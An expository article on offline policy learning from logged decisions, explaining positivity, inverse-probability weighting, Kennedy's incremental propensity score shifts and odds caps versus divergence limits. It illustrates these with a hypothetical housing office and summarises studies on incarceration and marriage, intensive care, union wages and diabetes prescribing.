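# Limiting how far a learned policy departs from logged behaviour: incremental propensity shifts and where they fail

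## Logged decisions, propensity scores and what the data can support

Offline policy learning looks for a better way to make decisions using only a record of past decisions, such as doctors' choices of drugs, a website's choices of recommendations or a language model's choices of words. The record shows what happened after the action taken, but not what would have happened under the alternatives. The recorded outcomes are therefore evidence of how well a new policy would perform if it mostly repeats the old choices, but estimates for a very different policy depend on guesses about outcomes that were never recorded.

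Researchers therefore limit how far a learned policy can depart from logged behaviour. One method comes from statistics, where *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions* (Kennedy, 2018) proposed multiplying each person's odds of receiving a treatment by a chosen factor, instead of assuming that everyone or nobody receives it. This shift never requires a treatment that a person had no chance of receiving. Whether it can also constrain a policy learned from a log depends on what each kind of limit bounds, and explaining that requires defining some terms.

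### A log of escalated reports

In a hypothetical housing office, a caseworker reads each tenant's report of unsafe conditions and either escalates it to an inspector or sends a standard letter. The office has a log of 10,000 reports. For each one, it records the facts the caseworker saw, the action taken, and whether the landlord fixed the hazard within thirty days. The office wants to train triage software on this log.

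A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *behaviour policy* is the one that chose the logged actions, here the caseworkers' combined habits. The *propensity score* is the probability that the behaviour policy escalates a report with given facts. Suppose caseworkers escalate 90% of repeat complaints, 50% of damp reports and 1% of noise complaints. They escalate every gas leak, as the law requires, and no reports about buildings outside the city, where the inspectors have no authority. A policy's *value* is the average outcome if it made all the decisions, here the share of hazards fixed. *Offline policy improvement* means using only the log to find a policy with a higher value than the caseworkers' own.

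Estimating that value requires assumptions, which *Incremental causal effects* (Bonvini, McClean and colleagues, 2021) sets out for treatments in general. *Consistency* means that the logged outcome of an escalated report is the outcome escalation would have produced for it. This fails if an inspector's visit to one flat also gets the neighbour's boiler repaired. *Exchangeability* means that among reports with the same recorded facts, escalation is as good as random. This would fail if caseworkers responded to how frightened a caller sounded, the log left that out, and frightened callers lived in worse buildings. *Positivity* means that every report has some chance of escalation and some chance of a letter. Reports of gas leaks and reports about buildings outside the city both violate it.

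### What weighting does with rare actions

Suppose the office asks what would happen if inspectors received every noise complaint. The log has 1,000 noise complaints, and caseworkers escalated ten of them to inspectors. Inverse-probability weighting weights each escalated complaint by one divided by its propensity, so at a propensity of 1% each gets a weight of 100 and the ten represent all 1,000. If landlords fixed the hazard in six of the ten cases, the estimated repair rate is 60%. One more repair would have raised it to 70%. For the buildings outside the city, the propensity is zero, so the weight is undefined and the method gives no estimate.

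For a new policy that escalates some reports and not others, the estimator is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(A_i\mid X_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A_i\mid X_i)}\,R_i,$$

where $X_i$ stands for the facts of report $i$, $A_i$ for the logged action and $R_i$ for the outcome. The fraction is the *density ratio*: the new policy's probability of the action divided by the behaviour policy's. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, show that each action adds to the variance in proportion to the new probability squared over the old one. In their simulation of a recommender with 10,000 items, the policy under evaluation used only the ten best. A log that concentrated on ten promising items gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as a log of uniformly random choices gave from 100,000.

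Writing the formula as a sum over logged actions also hides the division by zero. An action that nobody ever took has no row in the log and so no term in the sum, which means its outcomes silently count as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves that the estimate is then wrong by exactly the reward the new policy would collect from the missing actions, however large the log grows. In the paper's example, rewards run from −1 to 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. If the bad policy takes missing actions 60% of the time and each of them earns −1, the estimator counts a loss of 0.6 as zero and scores the bad policy at −0.1, the same as the good one.

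### Never, or not often enough

Positivity fails when some subgroups "rarely or never" receive a treatment of interest (Petersen, Porter and colleagues, 2010, *Diagnosing and Responding to Violations in the Positivity Assumption*). In a *structural* failure, the action cannot happen, such as sending a standard letter in reply to a gas leak. In a *practical* failure, the action could happen, but the log has too few examples of it or none. An impossible action is missing from every sample, so a structural failure always brings a practical one with it, as *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) points out. That paper also matches structural and practical to another common pair of terms, deterministic and stochastic.

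In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) distinguish structural positivity, which concerns whether any amount of data could identify the answer, from practical positivity, which concerns whether the data at hand can estimate it. They give a sample in which fifteen people share the same characteristics and all fifteen took the action under study. People like these may be unable to refuse, but the same sample could easily arise if 1% of them do, since the chance of seeing no refuser among fifteen is then 0.99 to the fifteenth power, or about 86%. Bonvini and colleagues call positivity testable in principle, and rarity in a sample is easy to see, but only outside knowledge, such as the law on gas leaks, can show whether an empty cell reflects a structural or a practical failure.

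A statistical model can fill such a cell by borrowing from similar people, but this assumes that the model is right. A small change in the model's settings can undo the repair. Zivich and colleagues estimated propensities in their sample with a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. When each final branch had to hold at least ten people, the estimates looked reasonable. With a minimum of five, the forest could return a propensity of exactly zero for the fifteen, which would again cause division by zero.

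*Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* (2026) gives an example of practical failure in hospital records. It covers patients who had respiratory virus tests, some of whom also had a measurement of BNP, a blood marker of heart strain. In 626 episodes the estimated probability of that measurement was below 1%, and clinicians had taken it in only three. Weighting raised the estimated share of positive virus tests from 9.28% to 10.87%. Capping the most extreme 1% of weights at each end, a few dozen weights in all, reversed the direction of the correction and gave an estimate of 8.54%.

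Capping weights in this way, or *truncation*, keeps everyone in the analysis but introduces some bias. *Trimming* drops the people whose propensities lie near 0 or 1. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods*, stress that trimming therefore changes the population that the results describe. If the office trimmed at 5%, it would drop all noise complaints from the study and learn nothing about how to handle them.

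### Changing the policy instead

Both repairs leave the proposed policy unchanged. The office could instead consider only policies it can evaluate from the log. *Intervention treatment distributions that depend on the observed treatment process* gives the minimum condition, that any action possible under the new policy must also be possible under the old one. Schmidt and Wikle (2026), in *Calibrated Bayesian Inference for Stochastic Intervention Effects*, call this weak positivity. It means the new policy must stay within the *support* of the behaviour policy, the set of actions to which that policy gives a probability above zero.

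Support alone is a weak safeguard. Schmidt and Wikle study a "power tilt", which raises the odds of treatment to a chosen power. It leaves a propensity of zero at zero, so it satisfies weak positivity. But with a power of one half, a propensity of 1% becomes 9.1%, and a propensity of 0.01% becomes 0.99%, 99 times its original value. The log also needs good *coverage*, meaning enough examples of the actions the new policy would take, and that calls for a limit on how far probabilities move.

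Any such limit needs a baseline, the *reference policy*. Often it is the behaviour policy, though it need not be: *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives guarantees for the case where the two differ, provided the behaviour policy covers the reference policy's actions in the situations that matter. In the housing office they are the same. Writing $p$ for an action's old probability and $q$ for its new one, the office could impose any of these:

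- An *odds cap* $\Gamma$ keeps the new odds, $q/(1-q)$, between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$ times the old odds.
- A *cap on the density ratio* keeps $q/p$ below a constant for every action.
- A *limit on an average divergence* lets individual ratios vary and restrains a summary of them. *KL divergence* is $\sum q\log(q/p)$, the average log ratio under the new policy. *Chi-squared divergence* is $\sum q^2/p-1$, the average squared ratio under the old policy, minus one.

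A divergence can also serve as a penalty. *Potential-Guided Flow Matching for Vision-Language-Action Policy Improvement* (2026), a paper on robot control, starts from the standard objective, which is to maximise an action's estimated quality minus a multiple of the KL divergence from the logged behaviour. *Less is More* (2026) notes that KL is finite only if the learned policy stays within the behaviour policy's support, and the same is true of chi-squared. All of these limits therefore give zero probability to any action the behaviour policy would never take, but they treat rare actions differently.

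*General Flexible f-divergence for Challenging Offline RL Datasets with Low Stochasticity* (2026) warns that keeping a learned policy close to logged behaviour can be too conservative when the log mixes decision-makers of very different skill. In an office with two excellent caseworkers and ten careless ones, for example, the policy would be held close to the careless decisions as well as the good ones.

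### From odds to ratios, and not back

Kennedy's shift multiplies the odds of escalation by a factor $\delta$, which gives

$$q=\frac{\delta p}{\delta p+1-p}.$$

With $\delta=1.5$, a 25% chance of escalation rises to 33%, and a 5% chance rises to about 7.3%. Propensities of 0 and 1 do not change. Bonvini and colleagues point out that multiplying the probability itself by 1.5, though simpler, can give a result above one.

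An odds factor $\delta$ of at least 1 keeps every density ratio between $1/\delta$ and $\delta$. Dividing the formula by $p$ gives a ratio of $\delta/(1+(\delta-1)p)$ for escalating, and the corresponding ratio for the letter is $1/(1+(\delta-1)p)$. Because $p$ lies between 0 and 1, the shared denominator lies between 1 and $\delta$, so the first ratio lies between 1 and $\delta$ and the second between $1/\delta$ and 1. For an odds factor below 1, the two actions swap roles, so an odds cap of $\Gamma$ keeps all ratios between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$.

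The average squared weight under the old policy equals the average weight under the new one, which cannot exceed $\delta$. If outcomes are scored 0 or 1, propensities are known and reports are independent, the variance of the weighted estimate from $n$ reports is therefore at most $\delta/n$. For 10,000 reports and $\delta=1.5$, the standard error is at most about 1.2 percentage points, however rare some escalations are. This bound applies only to one decision per report, because the ratios multiply over a sequence of decisions.

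Theorems about offline learning usually assume a bound of this kind. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes the strictest version, *all-policy coverage*, in which the log must cover every policy the learner might choose. A weaker version, *single-policy coverage*, guarantees only that the learner does at least as well as any policy the log covers well. An odds cap satisfies the strict version by restricting the candidate policies to those the log covers.

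However, a cap on density ratios does not cap the change in odds, as common actions show most clearly. Suppose caseworkers escalate 90% of repeat complaints. Under a ratio cap of 1.5, the software may escalate all of them, since 100% is only 1.11 times 90%, but the odds rise from nine to one to infinity. Limiting the increase in odds to a factor of 1.5 would cap the escalation rate at 93.1%. For noise complaints, which caseworkers escalate 1% of the time, the limits are nearly the same, at 1.5% under the ratio cap and 1.49% under the odds cap. Adding a floor of 1/1.5 on density ratios prevents the software from escalating every complaint of a given type, but still doesn't make the two kinds of limit equivalent. A propensity of 40% may rise to 60% with the density ratios for both escalating and not escalating within the limits, even though the odds grow by a factor of 2.25.

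The table gives the highest probability of escalation that each limit permits, applied to each kind of report separately.

| Old propensity | Odds factor 1.5 | Ratio cap 1.5 | Chi-squared at most 0.1 | KL at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.015% | 0.015% | 0.33% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 1.49% | 1.5% | 4.1% | 8.1% |
| 50% | 60% | 75% | 65.8% | 72.0% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

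The figure of 0.1 is arbitrary, and there is no natural way to convert between it and a factor of 1.5, so the useful comparison is how each column changes as actions get rarer. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) proves in general that, with the limit held fixed, chi-squared allows a small action probability $p$ to grow to the order of $\sqrt p$, while KL allows it to grow to the order of $1/\log(1/p)$, which shrinks far more slowly as $p$ falls. In the second row, KL allows an action to become about 225 times as likely, based on perhaps one example in the whole log.

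A KL limit is even looser when it applies to an average over situations. Suppose the average over all reports must stay within 0.1, and the software copies the caseworkers on 99 reports in a hundred. On the remaining one, it always takes an action that caseworkers took once in 10,000 times. The KL divergence on that report is the natural logarithm of 10,000, about 9.2, so the average is 0.092, within the limit. The average chi-squared divergence for the same policy is about 100, a thousand times the limit.

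## Incarceration and marriage: shifting the odds of treatment instead of fixing it

Kennedy developed the incremental shift partly to study whether going to prison makes young Americans less likely to marry. He and Valerio Bacak had analysed the survey he used in 2015 with a standard method, which compares fixed histories such as prison every year and prison never. That comparison violates positivity in both directions, because someone in the middle of a five-year sentence has no chance of spending next year free, and many other people have practically no chance of going to prison.

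The comparison also needs more data than the survey contains. Ten yearly records of whether someone was in prison can combine in 1,024 ways. Kennedy calculates that even a trial that assigned treatment by coin toss at each of ten visits would need nearly 12,000 patients to have a 99% chance of including every combination. The 2015 analysis avoided this problem by assuming that only the total number of years in prison matters, which leaves two numbers to estimate. If each year may have its own effect, the usual weighting method produces no estimates.

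Kennedy's reanalysis instead estimates how many people would have been married in 2010 if everyone's odds of prison had been, say, twice as high in every year.

### The shift and its two extremes

The shift multiplies each person's odds of treatment by $\delta$, which turns a propensity score of $p$ into $q=\delta p/(\delta p+1-p)$. Although $\delta$ is the same for everyone, the change in probability depends on the person's characteristics through the propensity score. At $\delta=1.5$, a 50% chance of treatment rises to 60%, while a 5% chance rises to only about 7%.

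As $\delta$ grows without limit, $q$ approaches 1 for everyone who has any chance of treatment and stays at 0 for everyone else. As $\delta$ falls towards zero, $q$ approaches 0 for everyone except people who were certain to receive treatment, for whom it stays at 1. If positivity holds, these extremes amount to treating everybody and treating nobody. If it fails, they are as close to that comparison as the data allow, so Kennedy suggests using the curve between them to check how much a conclusion depends on positivity.

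He also points out that other policies fit the same formula if $\delta$ can differ from person to person, since each person's $\delta$ is then the new policy's odds of treatment divided by the old odds. Multiplying odds therefore keeps a policy close to logged behaviour only if something also limits $\delta$.

### Why positivity drops out

With one treatment decision, the average outcome under the shift is

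$$\psi(\delta)=\mathbb E\big[q(X)\,\mu_1(X)+\{1-q(X)\}\,\mu_0(X)\big],$$

where $\mu_1(X)$ and $\mu_0(X)$ are the average outcomes of treated and untreated people with characteristics $X$. Suppose that in the housing office's log, landlords fixed 80% of damp problems after an escalation and 60% after a letter. Caseworkers escalated half of these reports, so landlords fixed 70% overall. At $\delta=1.5$ the software would escalate 60% of them, and the formula predicts a repair rate of 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%.

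For buildings outside the city, nobody knows what escalation would achieve ($\mu_1$), but $q$ is zero there, so the formula gives $\mu_1$ no weight. For gas leaks, which caseworkers always escalate, $\mu_0$ is unknown, but its weight is also zero. Kennedy's identification theorem therefore requires only consistency and exchangeability.

The theorem covers any number of periods. In each year $t$, the propensity score depends on everything on record up to then, including earlier treatment, and the shift applies to that year's odds. A sequence of treatments $a_1,\dots,a_T$, with each $a_t$ equal to 1 for treatment and 0 for none, then has the probability

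$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} q_t^{\,a_t}(1-q_t)^{1-a_t},$$

and between treatments people's circumstances change as they do in the data. If a year in prison costs someone a job, and unemployment raises the chance of prison the next year, the calculation includes that effect. However many years the study lasts, the result is a single curve, with one average outcome for each value of $\delta$.

### Estimating the curve

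The simplest estimator is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes. With $A=1$ for treated people and $A=0$ for untreated people, each person's weight is the density ratio

$$W=\frac{\delta A+1-A}{\delta p(X)+1-p(X)}.$$

At $\delta=1.5$, a treated person with a propensity of 1% has a weight of 1.49. The same person would have a weight of 100 in an estimate of what happens if everyone receives treatment. Each person's overall weight is the product of their yearly weights, so the overall weights vary more in longer studies.

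Outside a randomised trial, however, the propensity scores are themselves estimates, and their errors carry straight over into the weighted average. Inserting estimates of $p$, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ into the formula for $\psi(\delta)$ has a similar weakness. Kennedy's preferred estimator corrects for these errors with an *influence function*, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the data at each point. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over everyone in the sample of

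$$q\mu_1+(1-q)\mu_0+W(Y-\mu_A)+\frac{\delta(\mu_1-\mu_0)(A-p)}{(\delta p+1-p)^2}.$$

The first two terms add up to the predicted outcome under the shift. The term with $W$ corrects the outcome model, using the gap between a person's actual outcome $Y$ and the prediction for the treatment they received. The last term corrects the propensity model. It multiplies the gap between actual treatment and its predicted probability by the estimated treatment effect and by the rate at which $q$ changes with $p$.

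Kennedy divides the sample into groups and predicts each group's values with models fitted to the others, so that flexible machine-learning methods cannot overfit the records they are correcting. When there are many periods, the procedure works backwards. It predicts the final outcome from the final year's history and treatment, then averages the predictions for treatment and no treatment, weighted by the shifted probabilities. That average becomes the outcome to predict from the year before.

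The remaining error depends on products of the models' errors. If both models' errors shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$ as the sample size $n$ grows, the final estimate's error still shrinks at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$. For 10,000 records, these rates are 0.1 and 0.01, ignoring constants.

The error of Kennedy's estimator includes the square of the propensity model's error, which a better outcome model cannot offset. Many estimators for fixed treatments are *doubly robust*, meaning they approach the right answer if either the propensity model or the outcome model is correct. Kennedy's estimator lacks this property because the shift starts from the propensity score, so if that score is wrong, the estimate describes a shift from the wrong baseline.

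Kennedy tested the method in 500 simulated studies at each of three sample sizes. Each study had one treatment decision and four background variables, in a design known to be difficult for weighting methods. He varied $\delta$ from about 0.1 to 10. The corrected estimator did at least as well as the weighted and uncorrected versions in every setting. He also checked how often a 95% confidence band contained the entire true curve, and in some runs he gave the models distorted versions of the background variables.

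| Sample size | Simple models, true variables | Simple models, distorted variables | Flexible models, true variables | Flexible models, distorted variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 92.4% | 77.0% | 93.0% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 95.2% | 67.6% | 95.6% | 92.4% |
| 5,000 | 94.8% | 12.4% | 94.2% | 89.4% |

When the simple models were wrong, more data made the bands less reliable, because they narrowed around the wrong curve. Flexible models largely avoided this, though their bands' coverage was still below 95% when the variables were distorted.

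### The marriage curve

The data come from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which followed people who were 12 to 16 at the first interview. Kennedy used the yearly records from 2001 to 2010 for the 4,781 participants who had reported some delinquency at the start. The records include employment, earnings, drug use, gang membership and earlier spells in prison. The outcome is whether the person was married in 2010. He estimated the models with random forests and calculated the curve for $\delta$ from 0.2 to 5.

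In the actual data, 29.4% were married. Kennedy estimates that doubling the odds of prison every year would have reduced this to 28.1%, and quadrupling them to 23.6%. Halving or quartering the odds would have raised it only to 29.7%. The estimated odds ratios for marriage are 0.94 for doubling (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.00), 0.74 for quadrupling (0.59 to 0.91) and 1.01 for halving (0.95 to 1.08). To test for any effect, he checked whether a horizontal line could fit inside the confidence band for the whole curve, and it narrowly failed to fit (p = 0.049). There is reasonably good evidence that much more imprisonment would reduce marriage, but almost none that less imprisonment would increase it.

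Kennedy suggests that marriage may respond more to increases in imprisonment than to decreases. Part of that asymmetry could be arithmetic. For someone with a 2% chance of prison in a given year, quadrupling the odds adds 5.5 percentage points, while quartering them subtracts only 1.5. The yearly changes also accumulate, so a shift that is modest in any one year becomes large over a decade. If that person's yearly chance stayed at 2%, the chance of going to prison at least once in ten years would be 18%. With the odds quadrupled every year, it would be 54%.

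### When the log leaves something out

These estimates also assume that the survey recorded everything that affects both prison and marriage. In *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects*, Shen, Bacak and Kennedy (2026) calculate how badly an assumption of this kind would have to fail before a result disappeared. As an example, they study whether violence against teenagers makes them more likely to commit serious offences about five years later. Their data include both measures and 17 background variables for 3,781 people.

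Shen and colleagues suppose that something the survey missed could make the odds of suffering violence differ by up to a chosen factor between two teenagers with identical records. Once that factor reaches 3, the data are consistent with a 5.54% risk of offending at every value of $\delta$, and so with no effect. After allowing for sampling error, a factor of 2.1 is enough. For studies with several periods, they derive the corresponding limits in theory but have no practical way to estimate them, so the ten-year marriage study cannot yet be checked in the same way.

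Hidden factors can leave a wider or narrower range of possible answers for a small shift than for a policy of treating everyone, because the shift mixes uncertainty about treatment with uncertainty about no treatment. The paper's formula generally gives this range a width above zero even at $\delta=1$, where the shift leaves every propensity score unchanged.

This can happen with the damp reports. Suppose half of the callers sounded frightened, and caseworkers escalated exactly those reports but didn't record the fear in the log. For frightened callers, landlords fix 80% of problems after an escalation and 20% after a letter. For calm callers, they fix 60% either way. These rates match the log, where landlords fixed 80% of problems after an escalation, 60% after a letter and 70% overall.

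Suppose software instead escalates a random half of the damp reports. Its propensity score is the same as the caseworkers', so the estimate from the log is still 70%. In reality, landlords would fix half of the frightened callers' problems and 60% of the calm callers', or 55% overall. At $\delta=1.5$, the estimate is 72% and the true figure is 58%. No odds cap can prevent this loss, because it occurs even at $\delta=1$, where the software's behaviour can't be distinguished from the caseworkers' using the log.

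### Describing and prescribing

Kennedy expects incremental effects to be "more descriptive than prescriptive". They describe how outcomes would change if a treatment became more or less common through something like the existing process, without recommending who should get it. That suits his study of the effects of mass incarceration on society. It also suits an example from Bonvini and colleagues, in which paying for transport would make people on probation more likely to attend talk therapy without forcing anyone to go. Kennedy adds that one could, in theory, pick the $\delta$ with the best average outcome and use it as a decision rule.

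An average curve can hide opposite effects on different people, so *Nonparametric Estimation of Conditional Incremental Effects* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2022) estimates separate curves for people with different characteristics. It uses data on 13,011 deteriorating patients whom staff at 49 British hospitals assessed for intensive care. Some patients were almost certain to be admitted and others almost certain not to be. At every level of risk examined, estimated mortality within 28 days was lowest at $\delta=1$, the hospitals' existing practice. Multiplying the odds of admission by five gave higher estimated mortality than dividing them by five, which taken alone would suggest admitting fewer patients.

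Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, raising $\delta$ means more admissions, so average mortality can only rise, only fall or stay level. The best $\delta$ for any one type of patient is therefore at one end of the allowed range. If the mortality curve for all patients falls and then rises, intensive care must help some patients and harm others.

The shift also affects patients unequally. Cutting the odds to a fifth lowers a 90% chance of admission to 64% and a 10% chance to 2%, while multiplying them by five raises those chances to 98% and 36%. Lowering the odds therefore mainly affects patients whom doctors usually admit, and raising them mainly affects those they usually turn away. A minimum at $\delta=1$ would be expected if doctors were choosing well, but the estimated slopes were close to zero almost everywhere, so the minimum is weak evidence that the hospitals had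 found the best admission rate.

Ying, Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Incremental Causal Effect for Time to Treatment Initialization*, dispute Kennedy's caveat and argue that incremental effects can guide policy. They study when treatment starts, and their intervention multiplies the *hazard*, the rate at which patients who have not yet started treatment begin it, by a factor $\theta$. If a quarter of similar patients would normally start within a year, doubling the hazard raises that share to 44%, and quintupling the hazard raises it to 76%. As with odds, multiplying the hazard leaves a zero chance of treatment at zero, so positivity is again unnecessary. Each patient's weight is $\theta^{\Delta}e^{-(\theta-1)\Lambda}$, where $\Delta$ is 1 for patients who start during the study and 0 for the rest, and $\Lambda$ is the hazard accumulated until they start or the study ends. If $\theta$ is above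 1, the weight never exceeds $\theta$, however long the study lasts.

They applied this to 1,010 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and the drug methotrexate. The average number of tender joints after a year was 1.90. The estimate fell to 1.87 with a doubled hazard (95% confidence interval 1.81 to 1.93) and to 1.79 with a fivefold one (1.71 to 1.88). A result like this could support a guideline that encourages earlier prescribing, though it doesn't identify which patients should start earlier. The analysis assumes that information from the first visit accounts for when patients start, which is doubtful if doctors prescribe the drug because a patient has got worse since then.

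### Aiming at a treatment instead

Sometimes the question really is what would happen if everyone received a treatment, as far as that is possible. For this purpose, McClean, Levis and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal weighted and trimmed treatment effects with flip interventions*, propose choosing a target treatment and leaving alone anyone who would have received it anyway. Everyone else switches to the target with probability $f$, which can depend on their propensity score. The new probability of the target treatment is

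$$q=p+f\,(1-p).$$

If $f$ is zero wherever $p$ is zero, the intervention never requires an impossible treatment, so positivity is again unnecessary. Applying the rule literally over several periods requires a stronger form of exchangeability, because the rule depends on what each person would otherwise have done. Drawing the treatment directly from the new probabilities avoids that requirement.

Their example uses records of 545 American workers from 1980 to 1983 to compare pushing workers towards union membership every year with pushing them away from it. Average union membership differed by about 92 percentage points between the two interventions, close to the full contrast between always and never belonging to a union. Wages in 1983 were about 6% higher under the push towards membership, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 10%. McClean and colleagues caution that unrecorded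 differences between workers may have affected the result.

Some of the wage gap may also arise because joining a union early changes a worker's later circumstances, and therefore the later interventions. McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Propensity score weighting across counterfactual worlds*, define effects that remove this influence by weighting each person according to both possible histories at once. However, nobody could carry out the corresponding intervention, because a person lives through only one history.

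Flip interventions and incremental shifts both stay within the support of the behaviour policy, but they reweight the logged data by very different amounts. The union study set $f=1-e^{-20p}$, which is close to 1 except when $p$ is small. This raises a 25% chance of membership to 99.5%, a 5% chance to 65% and a 1% chance to 19%. For a worker who starts at 1%, the density ratio is about 19, compared with 1.49 under an incremental shift with $\delta=1.5$.

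## Diabetes prescriptions: learning how far to shift each patient

Kennedy's shift multiplies every patient's odds of treatment by the same $\delta$, so it cannot increase treatment among patients who benefit while reducing it among those who are harmed. In *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data*, Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues (2023) let $\delta$ depend on the patient and choose it to give the best average outcome. This turns a description of what would happen if a treatment became more common into a rule for deciding who gets it. One of their tests uses hospital records of people with diabetes to learn when to prescribe diabetes medication.

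### A factor for each patient

A patient with characteristics $x$ now has a factor $\delta(x)$, which turns the propensity score $p(x)$ into a new probability of treatment $q(x)$ by Kennedy's formula. Kennedy's theorem carries over too, so identifying the policy's value $V$ requires only consistency and exchangeability. Zhao and colleagues give two formulas for it:

$$V=\mathbb E\big[q\,\mu_1+(1-q)\,\mu_0\big]\qquad\text{and}\qquad V=\mathbb E\big[W\,Y\big],$$

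where $W$ is each person's density ratio. The outcome formula, on the left, averages the predicted outcomes with and without treatment. The weighting formula, on the right, reweights the recorded outcomes. The paper's third option, a "one-step" estimator, is Kennedy's corrected estimator for a single decision, with the patient's own $\delta$ in place of the common one.

To learn a policy, one picks a family of functions $\delta(x)$, estimates the value of each and keeps the best. A constraint can rule some of them out:

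$$\max_{q}\ \hat V(q)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat c(q)\le c.$$

For a budget, $\hat c$ is the average probability of treatment. If the housing office's inspectors can visit only 30% of addresses, $c$ is 0.3. For *demographic parity*, a fairness rule, $\hat c$ measures how far the average probability of treatment differs between groups, such as racial groups. A constraint can also require the outcomes of the worst-off patients to stay above some floor.

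### The simulation and the hospital records

The simulation has 1,000 people in two equally common groups, and the policy must satisfy demographic parity between them. By the paper's formulas, about 31% of one group and 2% of the other receive treatment in the log. Propensities in the rarely treated group are low but above zero, from about 0.5% to 7%, so the positivity failure is practical rather than structural. On average, treatment raises the outcome by 25 points in the rarely treated group and has no effect in the other.

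Zhao and colleagues compared six methods over 100 repetitions, scoring each learned policy on 100,000 new people. Three standard methods used rules that treat everyone whose linear score is above zero, and estimated value by inverse-probability weighting, an outcome model, or a doubly robust combination of the two. The other three used incremental policies, with $\delta$ equal to the exponential of a linear score, and estimated value with the outcome formula, the weighting formula or the one-step estimator.

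The outcome formula and the one-step estimator found the best policies. Results from the weighting formula varied widely between repetitions, as Kennedy also found. The three standard methods did worst, and the two that use inverse propensities produced no result whenever the random forest estimated a propensity of exactly zero. When every treatment was common and there was no fairness constraint, the standard and incremental methods performed about equally well.

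Rare treatments may not explain the whole gap. In another version of the simulation, with 500 people, Zhao and colleagues gave every method correctly specified models. The standard outcome-model method still did badly, even though it doesn't use weights and a correct model can extrapolate safely to people who rarely receive treatment. Part of the incremental policies' advantage may come from the fact that they change smoothly. A small change in a yes-or-no rule either changes nobody's treatment or switches several people at once, which makes a tight fairness constraint hard to satisfy.

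The diabetes records come from 130 American hospitals between 1999 and 2008. Zhao and colleagues used seven patient characteristics, including age, race and number of diagnoses, and required demographic parity by race. The data violate positivity for some kinds of patient, so nobody can tell how those patients would have fared under the other choice. The researchers therefore simulated the outcomes. In each of 50 repetitions, they learned policies from 500 patients and tested them on 2,000 others. The incremental methods did consistently better than the standard ones, and the results of standard weighting varied enormously.

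These results provide little evidence about prescribing. In the simulated outcomes, the average effect of medication is 20(R − M² − e^D), where R is race (coded 0 or 1), M is the number of medications and D is the number of diagnoses. If M and D are plain counts, the effect is never positive, so the best policy would be to prescribe to nobody, which automatically satisfies demographic parity.

### The best policy under an odds cap

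Suppose the learner may choose any $\delta(x)$ between $1/\Gamma$ and $\Gamma$, with no budget or fairness constraint. The average outcome for patients of type $x$ is

$$\mu_0(x)+q(x)\,\{\mu_1(x)-\mu_0(x)\},$$

and $q(x)$ rises steadily with $\delta(x)$. If treatment helps, the best choice is therefore $\delta(x)=\Gamma$, and if it harms, the best choice is $1/\Gamma$. Types don't affect one another, so doing this for each of them gives the best policy overall. With a budget, the rule is the same except that the benefit has to exceed a cutoff, instead of zero, before a type gets $\Gamma$.

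The next table applies this to the housing office with $\Gamma=1.5$. The effects for noise and repeat complaints are invented. The last column gives the gain from always choosing the better action.

| Type of report | Old chance of escalation | Effect of escalation on repairs | New chance | Gain in repair rate | Gain without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1% | +30 points | 1.49% | 0.15 points | 29.7 points |
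| Damp | 50% | +20 points | 60% | 2.0 points | 10 points |
| Repeat complaint | 90% | −10 points | 85.7% | 0.43 points | 9 points |

The cap gives up most of the possible gain, especially where caseworkers almost never take the better action. It also limits the damage from mistakes. An odds cap of $\Gamma$ can change a probability by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt\Gamma-1}{\sqrt\Gamma+1},$$

which is 10.1 percentage points for $\Gamma=1.5$ and 50 points for $\Gamma=9$. With outcomes scored from 0 to 1, a policy under the smaller cap can do at most 10.1 points worse than the caseworkers, even if the learner gets the sign of every effect wrong. This does assume that the propensities are right and that the log leaves out nothing important.

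### Within the support, but not close

Zhao and colleagues set no such cap. Their proofs assume that $\delta$ is bounded, but in their experiments the coefficients of the linear score can take any value, so $\delta$ can be as large or as small as the optimiser likes. At a propensity of 0.001 and $\delta=1000$, the new policy treats half the patients:

$$q=\frac{1000\times0.001}{1000\times0.001+0.999}\approx0.50.$$

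Each treated patient in the log then has a weight of about 500. If all 10,000 patients in a log were like this, about ten of them would have received treatment, and those ten would represent 5,000. The average squared weight is about 250, so the weighted estimate would be roughly as precise as one from 40 patients who had followed the new policy.

The policy stays within the support of the behaviour policy, and the identification formulas remain correct. But wherever both actions are possible and nothing limits $\delta$, the best $\delta$ tends towards infinity or zero, which brings back the yes-or-no rules that incremental policies were supposed to replace. The method needs a small odds cap to keep the shift slight, although Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, describe it as learning a policy that "slightly shifts" from observed behaviour.

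A fairness constraint can even force a large shift when past decisions were very unequal. In the simulation, the odds of treatment differ by a factor of about 22 between two people who are identical except for their group. The parity constraint allows the groups' average treatment rates to differ by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Even a policy that shifted everyone's odds by the full cap $\Gamma$, up in one group and down in the other, could not meet that constraint unless $\Gamma$ were above roughly 4.3.

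The random forest sometimes estimated a propensity of zero for people whose true propensity was small but positive. An incremental policy built on these estimates can never treat those people, whatever their $\delta$, and in this simulation they are likely to belong to the group that benefits most.

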